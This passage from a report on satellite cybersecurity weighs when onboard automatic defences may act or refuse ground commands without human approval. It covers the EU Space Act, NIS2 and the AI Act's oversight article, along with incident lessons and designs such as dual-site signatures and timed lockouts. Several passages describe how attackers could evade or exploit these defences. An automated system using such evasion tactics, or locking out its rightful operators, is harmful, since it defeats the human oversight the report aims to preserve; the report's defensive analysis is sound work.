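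An automatic response can itself be an incident under NIS2, whose definition covers any event that compromises the availability of a service, whether or not there is an attacker. If a detector wrongly shuts down a broadband payload and thousands of customers lose their connection, the operator may have to report the shutdown. Regulators could learn from such reports how often automatic defences misfire, a figure that SpaceCOP's and Silent Shield's developers have not published.

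### The Space Act after the November vote

The proposed EU Space Act would extend binding security duties to spacecraft. The European Commission published it in June 2025, and it binds nobody until the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. According to Mondaq's *Beyond NIS 2*, the three institutions disagree most sharply on how the Act should relate to NIS2:

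| Version | Security duties in the Act | Relation to NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Attack tests before launch and at least every three years afterwards; authentication between control centre and spacecraft; encryption according to risk; checks on suppliers | Replaces NIS2's risk-management duties for space operators |
| Council compromise, December 2025 | Mostly the same | "Without prejudice" to NIS2 |
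| Parliament's industry committee | Deletes the separate provisions on attack tests, cryptography and suppliers | Leaves these matters to NIS2 |

The attack tests would matter most for automatic defence, because an operator could use them to measure how many attacks its defence system stops and how often that system interrupts the mission by mistake. The duties Mondaq lists don't include a rule on which responses need human involvement.

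The committee's members want to integrate the Act's security measures into the scope of NIS2, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*. Elena Donazzan, the lawmaker in charge of the file, said the committee wanted to avoid a special law that repeated existing duties, Key4biz's *Eu Space Act, ok dalla Commissione Itre dell’Europarlamento* reports. The change could leave a gap, because NIS2 covers ground infrastructure but not spacecraft. Operators would have binding duties for their satellites if the final law extended NIS2 to spacecraft, but nobody would have to test a satellite's defences if it only removed provisions from the Act.

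The committee would also treat some applications as approved if the authority misses its deadline, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). There would be exceptions, but unless they cover security, a satellite could gain approval before officials finish reviewing what its software may do on its own.

On 9 November 2026, CYSAT described the Act as stuck in the Council. Ten days later the committee adopted its position by 72 votes to 1 and backed opening negotiations, so the Act is moving again, at least in Parliament. The Council has further to go. Every member state still had a reservation in May, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report on the *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). The Council's presidency had not changed the cybersecurity provisions because it first needed to align them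 with a wider reform of incident reporting.

The Act also has opponents abroad, because it would apply to foreign companies that sell space services or data in the EU. About a dozen American officials argued against it to EU diplomats in Brussels on the day of the committee vote, according to UNN's *US opposed the EU’s new space law* (2026).

### Would the AI Act's oversight article reach a satellite?

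Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is the most direct European rule on human control. It requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". People must also be able to intervene or stop the system safely. These requirements would be demanding for a learned defender on a low-orbit satellite with an oversight delay of 4.5 hours.

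The EU AI Act probably doesn't apply to most of these defences. The Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, so SpaceCOP's fixed rules and an ordinary cyber-safe mode fall outside it. SpaceCOP's autoencoders would probably count as AI, but they would also have to be high-risk to be covered. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks. Space operators that don't provide such networks fall into a separate category, which the list leaves out.

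Even on a communications satellite, a purely defensive program would probably not count as a safety component under the Act, because one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory notes that guide courts, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. However, the Aerospace Corporation recommends integrating intrusion detection with fault protection. A learned system that did both jobs would also protect the satellite from physical damage, so its maker could not rely on that recital.

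| Onboard defender | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules written by engineers | No |
| Learned detector used only for cybersecurity | Probably not |
| Learned system for both attacks and faults, on a public communications satellite | Possibly |
| The same system on a weather satellite | Probably not |
| Any of these used exclusively for defence or national security | No |

The Act can also classify AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The listed product laws include one on radio equipment but none on spacecraft, so this route is more likely to matter for a ground terminal.

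None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A satellite launched in early 2027 could therefore operate for ten years without meeting Article 14, although uploading a very different agent might end the exemption.

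### Who answers for an automatic outage

If an automatic defence wrongly isolates a communications payload for two hours, the operator may have to explain this to a regulator under NIS2, but what it owes its customers depends largely on their contract. *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that security chiefs in the space industry called for clear service terms after a disruption cut Ukrainian forces off from SpaceX's Starlink service. Whatever caused that disruption, a customer cut off by an automatic defence would want the same clarity. The contract could state which alerts allow the operator's software to suspend service, for how long, and whether the customer receives compensation for a false alarm.

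If the defender blocks an avoidance manoeuvre and the satellite hits another one, the 1972 Liability Convention requires a state that launched the satellite to pay for the damage only if that state, or people for whom it is responsible, were at fault. The fault might lie with the engineer who set the threshold, the company that supplied the detector or the operator who approved its use months earlier. The convention contains no test for deciding which of them was at fault. The Space Act may not help either, since the Council's report records that member states want clarity on how it would affect their liability.

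The texts also leave open whether approving actions in advance counts as human oversight. Silent Shield's developers plan to allow only pre-approved actions. On a strict reading of Article 14, this isn't enough, because people must be able to oversee a system while it is in use. But the article also allows oversight to vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so pre-approval might be enough on a looser reading.

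The looser reading is easier to defend when the situation stays close to the one that people approved. Suppose engineers decide in March, when a payload carries only test traffic, that two independent alerts justify isolating it. By October an emergency service depends on the payload. If the alerts come during a flood, the satellite will disconnect the rescuers under the engineers' rule, without anyone having decided whether it should do so in an emergency.

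## Dividing authority between spacecraft and ground

Engineers who approve a defensive action in advance have to weigh what it will cost if the alert is false against what it will save if the attack is real. The incidents, tests and detectors described so far offer some guidance, mainly about who was able to act and what they knew at the time:

| Case | Oversight delay | Who could act | Evidence they had | Was it reversible? | What decided the outcome |
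|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KA-SAT | Almost all human decision time | Staff at two companies | A traffic flood, but no sign of the intruder | Yes, though some customers waited four weeks or more | Modems obeyed commands from a trusted network |
| OPS-SAT | Not published | ESA staff | Advance knowledge of the attack | Yes, by a reset | A reset that operators could always use |
| Moonlighter | Until the next pass | The organisers | Every command, before the pass | Not published | Few passes and a review of commands |
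| ION | Until the next pass | The organisers | Not published | Not published | Isolation from the commercial mission |
| Voyager 2 | At least 37 hours | The ground team, with a scheduled reset on board | A faint carrier signal | Yes | A powerful transmitter, with the reset in reserve |
| SOHO | Almost all human decision time | Operators and a hard-wired emergency mode | Stored telemetry that nobody checked | Yes, after months of work | Operators switched off a working gyroscope |
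| Hitomi | Hours between passes | Onboard software and ground staff | Telemetry that nobody examined | Yes, until the satellite broke apart | Wrong thruster settings sent 27 days earlier |
| SpaceCOP and Silent Shield | At least until an alert reaches the ground | People only | Alerts from the detector | Alerts change nothing on board | No automatic response to judge yet |

The learning agents are not in the table because they have faced only simulated attackers.

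Signal travel time was not the deciding factor in any of the three failures. KA-SAT's staff did not know about the intruder, and SOHO's and Hitomi's teams had telemetry that nobody examined in time. Only Voyager 2's team had to work with a long signal delay, and the delay was acceptable because the spacecraft was in no immediate danger.

SOHO's operators overruled an automatic function that was working, Hitomi's software applied settings that people had got wrong, and KA-SAT's modems executed an intruder's commands. Always giving the software the final say might have saved SOHO but not Hitomi, and KA-SAT lost its modems because they accepted whatever the control centre sent. None of these cases involved an automatic defence responding to a hostile attacker, so the argument for one has to be based on the likelihood and consequences of different outcomes.

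### When acting alone pays

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. L is the damage to expect if the spacecraft waits for a person, R is the damage that remains if it acts at once, and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm. Waiting costs pL on average, because a false alarm does no harm if nothing happens. Acting costs pR + (1 − p)C. The spacecraft should therefore act alone when

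p(L − R) > (1 − p)C

Dividing by p gives a more convenient form:

L − R > C × (1 − p)/p

The fraction on the right is the odds against a real attack. The detector in the earlier example raises about 315 false alarms for each attack, so the odds are about 315 to 1. If two detectors have to agree within ten minutes, the odds fall to 3.8 to 1.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Damage it must avert at 315 to 1 | Damage it must avert at 3.8 to 1 |
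|---|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | 1 day of service | 315 days | 3.8 days |
| Payload off for three hours | 0.125 day | 39 days | about half a day |
| Refusing one command | 0.01 day (14 minutes) | about 3 days | about 55 minutes |

A single detector's alarm justifies entering safe mode only if the attack could cause the loss of at least 316 days of service. This threshold applies even if safe mode would stop the attack completely, because R also includes the loss caused by the response itself. Refusing a command has a much lower threshold, which many attacks would exceed.

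A response can pass this test and still be the wrong choice, because a less disruptive one may do nearly as well. Suppose an attack would cause 400 days of lost service. Safe mode would avert almost all of that, which is more than the 315 days required. But if refusing one command would avert 380 days, safe mode would avert at most 20 more and lose another 0.99 day of service. At 315 to 1, losing that extra 0.99 day is justified only if it averts about 312 more days. The software should refuse the command and leave the spacecraft running.

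### How the delay changes the answer

A longer oversight delay raises L because the attack has more time to do damage. Suppose an intruder is corrupting stored images, and each hour of access requires a day of repeat observations. Refusing the command that gives the intruder access would prevent all of the corruption. At 315 to 1, refusal is worthwhile only if it averts more than 3.15 days of repeat observations, which happens when people would take longer than 3 hours and 9 minutes to respond.

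The geostationary satellite in the earlier example has an oversight delay of 37 minutes, so it should wait. The low-orbit satellite, with a delay of 4.5 hours, should act. But if the low-orbit satellite raises its alert just as a pass begins, the operators can send a command on the next pass, 90 minutes later, so the satellite should wait too. Since the satellite has its pass schedule, its authority could depend on how soon the operators can answer. An attacker who knows the schedule would strike just after a pass, when the delay is longest.

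Other attacks do all their damage at once. A command that overwrites a computer's startup software does the same harm whether the answer comes after 37 minutes or 4.5 hours, so a relay satellite would not help. L can also rise suddenly. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack that overloads the computer with awkward input and delays a heater until the battery is too cold to restart. If that takes two hours, an answer after 90 minutes saves the mission, but one after three hours is too late.

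R. Kratos' *AI-Powered On-Orbit Intrusion Detection Becomes a New Line of Defense* reports that onboard detectors could cut detection times from hours to seconds. This would limit the damage if the spacecraft acted at once, but most of the benefit would be lost if the alert sat in memory for three hours.

### Where the rule is weak

The value of p is uncertain because the behaviours that SpaceCOP looks for only suggest an attack (Via Satellite, 2025) and operators have no reliable figure for how often attacks occur. If attacks come once in ten years instead of once a year, the odds against a real attack rise to 3,150 to 1, and even refusing a command is worthwhile only if it averts a month of lost service. Operators can therefore test each action at both ends of a plausible range of odds. An action that is worthwhile at 3,150 to 1 is a good candidate for advance approval, while one that is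 worthwhile only at 30 to 1 should wait for better evidence.

An adversary can also influence p by avoiding behaviour that raises alerts or by raising alerts on purpose. In the second case, the damage comes from the response. If an otherwise harmless trick triggers a one-day safe mode, L is zero and R is one day, so responding makes things worse even though the attack is real.

A cap on automatic shutdowns would limit how much service an attacker could disrupt by triggering them. For example, software might be allowed to turn the payload off for at most one hour between contacts. With four passes a day, the attacker could disrupt at most about four hours of service a day. But the attacker could use up the hour with a decoy and then begin the real attack, when the software could no longer turn the payload off. A cap therefore suits responses that interrupt service better than refusals of dangerous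 commands.

The loss of a spacecraft is hard to value. If a satellite has five years left, destroying it loses at least 1,826 days of service. With 315 false alarms for every real attack, entering a one-day safe mode at each alarm would then save more service than it loses on average if a real attack had more than about a 17% chance of destroying the satellite. But counting days of service leaves out the debris from a collision, which could damage other people's satellites. It also treats a certain loss of ten days as equal to a 1% chance of losing 1,000 days. An operator with hundreds of satellites can accept that, but a company with only one may go out of business if that satellite is lost.

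### Actions that people can take back

Responses that disrupt the mission least tend to be narrow and easy to reverse. Abbasi and colleagues rank recovery steps accordingly, with responders first revoking and replacing keys, then shutting down the affected subsystems, and only then isolating more of the spacecraft. Any isolation should leave operators able to observe and command the spacecraft. Starting with narrow steps keeps most of the mission running but may miss part of the intrusion.

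Their order suits people on the ground better than software on board. If a satellite revokes a key between passes, the next ground station to contact it may have only the old key, so its operators could not reverse the change by radio. Onboard software should limit its first response to a single command or subsystem, and replace keys only if the satellite and its ground stations already hold the new ones.

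Some defences need no alert. Pavur and Martinovic review a proposal to reload a satellite's software automatically and often from a verified copy, which limits how long an intruder can stay. With a weekly reload, an intruder who arrived at a random time would have an average of 3.5 days before the next reload. If each reload took ten minutes, the satellite would lose less than nine hours of service a year, whatever the value of p. However, each reload from a read-only copy would also erase security fixes installed after that copy was made.

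Operators can limit the harm from a false alarm by making each response lapse unless a person confirms it. At 315 false alarms for each real one, a payload shutdown that ends after 4.5 hours must prevent 59 days of damage to be worthwhile. One that lasts two days because nobody has asked for the report must prevent 630 days of damage. SPARTA already applies expiry to access rights. The Aerospace Corporation's requirements list *Attempting access to an access-controlled system resulting in unauthorized access* requires permission to use certain payload data to end with the task or the pass.

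Requiring operators to confirm a response at the next contact may give them too little time, because those in the earlier example cannot decide within a single pass. They should be able to send a short command that extends the response until the following pass without having to decide whether the attack is real.

A response that lapses also gives an attacker a reason to jam the contact, whereas jamming prolongs a response that continues until somebody cancels it. The choice should depend on whether ending the response too early or keeping it too long would do more harm. A refusal to take commands from a ground station should lapse, because otherwise it could lock out the owner permanently. A quarantine of one suspicious file can continue, because it does almost no harm.

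Irreversible actions are safer with a hold that gives people time to veto them. Replacing the stored recovery software is rarely urgent, so that command could be held for 4.5 hours, but a manoeuvre to avoid a collision in two hours could not. For missions with astronauts, The Aerospace Corporation suggests that the crew could verify high-risk commands before the spacecraft carries them out. The crew could answer without waiting for a ground-station pass, although they may be tired or busy with the same emergency.

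### Two approvals and a separate way back

The Aerospace Corporation's *Two-Person Rule* (2022) calls for two authorised people to be present whenever anyone accesses a system that can command a spacecraft. That would be hard to combine with automated ground networks, where most contacts need no operator. The corporation's narrower control, *AC-3(2)*, requires two approvals only for commands that the organisation chooses. An operator could apply it to steps such as emptying the fuel tanks without affecting routine contacts.

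Requiring more approvals makes misuse harder but also makes it harder to act in time. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of stealing any one approver's key, and each approver has a 90% chance of answering in time. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Approvals required | Chance that the intruder can approve | Chance that the operators can approve in time |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 5% | 90% |
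| Two named people | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two of three people | 0.7% | 97% |

Requiring signatures from any two of three approvers is the best compromise here. But if the approvers share a network, and there is a 2% chance that one intrusion exposes all their keys, an intruder's chance of obtaining two keys rises from 0.7% to 2.7%. The spacecraft should also check both signatures itself, because an intruder who controls the control centre's software can skip any check done only there.

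People should always decide whether to take action outside their own system. Pavur and Martinovic report a proposal to let operators jam an attacker's transmissions or corrupt files to regain a satellite, and note that such rights are highly controversial. Software that misidentified the attacker could disrupt an innocent operator's mission, and the owner would miss that harm if it counted only its own days of lost service.

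An intruder may also take over the main ground station. Pavur and Martinovic describe a proposal for backup stations with restricted permissions, which would let the owner regain control. The restriction matters because a backup with full permissions would give intruders another way in. The backup might be allowed only to restore software, replace keys and end an automatic response. Operators could rent the antenna, but they should keep the recovery keys.

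The Aerospace Corporation calls for a trusted path for sensitive actions such as managing keys and activating new software. This path would have stronger checks, accept few types of command, and show in telemetry when it is active. Operators have to practise using this path, since SOHO and Hitomi both failed through rarely used functions. If the path shares a radio with ordinary commands, malicious firmware in that radio could block both.

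### Records and mission phases

Operators need to know why an automatic action happened to decide sensibly whether to confirm or cancel it. The Aerospace Corporation wants a tamper-evident record, like an aircraft's black box, that preserves recent commands, memory contents and internal messages. The spacecraft would send fingerprints of the log to the ground at each pass so that later changes could be detected. Software would filter and summarise the record before transmission. Another of its requirements, *Not knowing that you were attacked, or attack was attempted*, has each mission set a deadline for sending its cyber data to the ground.

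The summary might need only 200 bytes to give the rule's name, the main evidence, the action and its expiry time. A 9.6 kbit/s link would send that in less than a fifth of a second, compared with seven minutes for the full evidence. Operators could use the summary to extend or cancel the action during the same pass, if they trust the computer that wrote it.

The right amount of authority also changes during a mission. The Aerospace Corporation asks organisations to write a policy that states which operators and stations may send which families of commands in each phase and mode, and to test it in simulators. The same principle can govern automatic responses, as in this illustration:

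| Phase | What is different | Suitable authority for the software |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks in orbit | No record of normal behaviour yet, but more staff and passes | Record and alert, and enforce a few fixed limits |
| Routine operation | Known behaviour and long gaps between passes | Refuse dangerous commands and isolate a payload for a limited time |
| Engine burn | A restart could stop the burn halfway | Hold new commands, but do not restart or change mode |
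| Safe mode | Less telemetry for operators | Require stronger authentication |
| End of life | Operators deliberately empty the tanks and drain the battery | Allow these commands with two approvals |

The Aerospace Corporation warns that isolating equipment, restarting a computer or changing mode could conflict with safety procedures during engine burns, human spaceflight or time-sensitive observations. If defences are restricted during these phases, an attacker could switch them off by falsifying the recorded mission phase, so changing the phase should require two approvals.

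Restricting access more tightly in safe mode can make a spacecraft harder to rescue. The Aerospace Corporation recommends shortening the list of accepted ground stations during anomalies and unscheduled contacts. But operators in an emergency may need any large antenna available, as SOHO's team did. To allow for this, operators could put emergency stations on the list before launch and limit them to recovery commands.

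### Obeying or refusing the ground

The most difficult decision is whether a spacecraft may reject valid commands from its own control centre. If it must obey them all, anyone who takes over the centre also controls the spacecraft. But if it can reject them, a false alarm or a badly chosen threshold for rejection may lock out its owners.

One argument for having spacecraft obey commands from the ground is that few commands are hostile. If a mission sends 100 commands a day and its software wrongly refuses one in 10,000, it will refuse three or four legitimate commands a year. These refusals are more likely during emergencies, when operators send their most unusual commands. A command to restart a frozen computer or turn a tumbling spacecraft may look unlike anything in the software's record of normal behaviour, and refusing it could end the mission.

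If a spacecraft keeps obeying its control centre during an intrusion, the problem also stays on the ground, where people can fix it. Staff can disconnect the centre, replace its computers and issue new passwords, but they cannot visit the spacecraft. An intruder might hold the centre for ten days, but if the spacecraft permanently stops accepting its owner's commands, it is lost. Obedience is easier to test too, because engineers can check in advance what each command does, but they cannot list every situation in which software might decide that its owner has become an attacker.

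Ten days is ample time to destroy a satellite, which weakens this argument. Pavur and Martinovic call the ground station a single point of failure, and Bailey and Tinney write that "a valid command can still be malicious."

A spacecraft that can refuse commands also has some protection against mistakes. Abbasi and colleagues describe ROSAT, an X-ray satellite whose misconfigured software pointed its telescope at the Sun. Nothing on board shut the instrument down, and the sunlight destroyed a sensor. A rule against pointing at the Sun would work without anyone needing to know whether the cause was an error or an attack.

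This strengthens the case for refusal, because p for a command check is the probability that the command is harmful, whatever the sender intended. Suppose the 315 false alarms come with one attack and ten dangerous mistakes a year. There are then about 29 false alarms for each harmful command, compared with 315 when only the attack is counted. If each refusal loses 0.01 day of service, refusing is worthwhile when stopping a harmful command saves more than about seven hours of service.

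The spacecraft can also judge a command by how it arrives. Abbasi and colleagues suggest trusting a message more if it arrives during an expected contact, from a plausible direction and at the right signal strength. A requirement from The Aerospace Corporation would let a satellite reject commands while it is over chosen regions. Either check could stop someone who has stolen a key and rented an antenna, but not an intruder in the control centre, whose commands would come from the right antenna at the right time.

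### Limits, second sites and timers

A spacecraft that refuses only commands outside agreed limits does not need to determine who sent them. SPARTA's checks on hazardous commands are one example, and Abbasi and colleagues propose filters that reject commands that would break the laws of motion. Such a filter should also track the combined effect of the commands it accepts. Suppose a satellite has enough fuel to change its speed by 100 metres per second, and the filter limits the total change between contacts to 0.1 metres per second. With four contacts a day, an intruder would need 250 days to use up fuel that could otherwise be gone in an afternoon.

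An intruder can still do anything within the limits, such as deleting images or switching off a customer's service. Operators can undo or survive much of this, so the limits do protect the spacecraft itself. But legitimate operators will sometimes need to exceed the limits, for example to avoid a collision, and will have to change them as the spacecraft ages.

If the control centre can change the limits alone, so can an intruder there. A second ground site could approve such changes:

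1. The control centre prepares a command that exceeds a limit and signs it.
2. The second site receives the command, works out with its own software what it would do, and compares this with the flight plan.
3. If the two agree, the second site adds its own signature.
4. The spacecraft carries out the command only if both signatures are valid and have not expired.

For a planned manoeuvre, both sites can sign before the pass, so the check adds no delay in orbit. The second site needs its own key but not its own antenna, because its signature can travel with the command. It also needs independent information, because if its staff see only a description written by the control centre's software, an attacker who has hijacked the centre could show them a harmless manoeuvre and send a different one for signature.

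With this arrangement, an intruder at the main site can propose a destructive command but cannot complete it. The intruder can still block legitimate commands by withholding the first signature, and a power cut at the second site would have the same effect. A third site would solve both problems if any two signatures were enough. The spacecraft should also require two signatures to cancel a site's key. Otherwise an intruder who controlled one site could cancel the other sites' keys.

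The second site provides little protection if both sites use the same login system, software supplier or staff. A small company may have only one control room and a few engineers. It could give the second key to a partner or insurer, but that organisation would need someone who understands the satellite and is available at night.

A timer can prevent the satellite from permanently locking out its operators. The satellite might refuse commands outside its limits for a set period, then accept them from a holder of the recovery key. The period has to be long enough for staff to remove an intruder from the ground network and short enough for the satellite to survive without those commands. If removal takes 10 days and the satellite can survive for 30, a 20-day timer would work. If the satellite can survive for only 5, no timer setting works, and the owner needs a second site that can act sooner.

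Designers can make it safer for a spacecraft to refuse commands by building it to operate for longer without instructions from the ground. A spacecraft that needs new instructions every day has little choice but to accept them, even if they come from an attacker. The wind turbines connected through KA-SAT could similarly tolerate a lost link because they could operate on their own.

These partial answers work better together than alone. One possible division is:

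| Type of command | What the spacecraft requires |
|---|---|
| Within the limits and easy to reverse | One valid signature |
| Outside the limits but sometimes necessary | Signatures from two sites |
| Likely to remove the last way to command the spacecraft | Refusal, unless two sites have already ended the mission |
| Restoring control after an intrusion | The recovery key, limited to recovery commands |

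Normal work would continue almost unchanged, and an intruder in one control centre could interrupt the mission but not easily destroy the spacecraft. Someone with keys from two sites could still destroy it, and an owner who lost too many keys would lose control of it.

An exercise like Moonlighter could test this arrangement by putting one team in a hijacked control centre and another at the second site. The organisers could measure how much damage the intruders do and how often the rightful operators lock themselves out.

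### Chemical plants, aircraft and drones

Abbasi and colleagues contrast spacecraft with chemical plants, where engineers can replace controllers and recalibrate sensors while the underlying process continues. On a spacecraft, the equipment and the mission are inseparable, and nobody can service either.

The decision rule applies equally well to a plant, but a wrongful lockout does less harm there. If the controller wrongly rejects its remote operators' commands, an engineer can go to the site and replace it, so the whole system isn't lost. A plant's controller can therefore have more freedom to reject commands, provided that doing so leaves the process in a safe state. The plant also has less need for a recovery copy that lasts for decades without service.

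Physical limits carry over most directly. Abbasi and colleagues describe how Stuxnet, malware that attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, drove centrifuges from about 1,064 Hz to a reported 1,410 Hz in short bursts that wore them out. An independent limit of, say, 1,100 Hz would have blocked those bursts even if the malware went undetected. To block the sudden slowdowns that were also part of the attack, the plant would have needed a second limit on how fast the speed could change.

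In a talk summarised in the same report, Knut Eckstein of ESA compares spacecraft with other mobile machines that depend on networks. He notes that spacecraft do not have the longest communication outages, but that aircraft and drones can return to base, where technicians can connect a cable. This suggests that an aircraft or drone could safely postpone some decisions until it lands, such as replacing its keys or reloading its software. A spacecraft has to make these decisions itself or receive them by radio for as long as it flies. The comparison offers less guidance on undersea vehicles or unattended energy sites, where whether a decision could wait would depend on how soon a person could get there.
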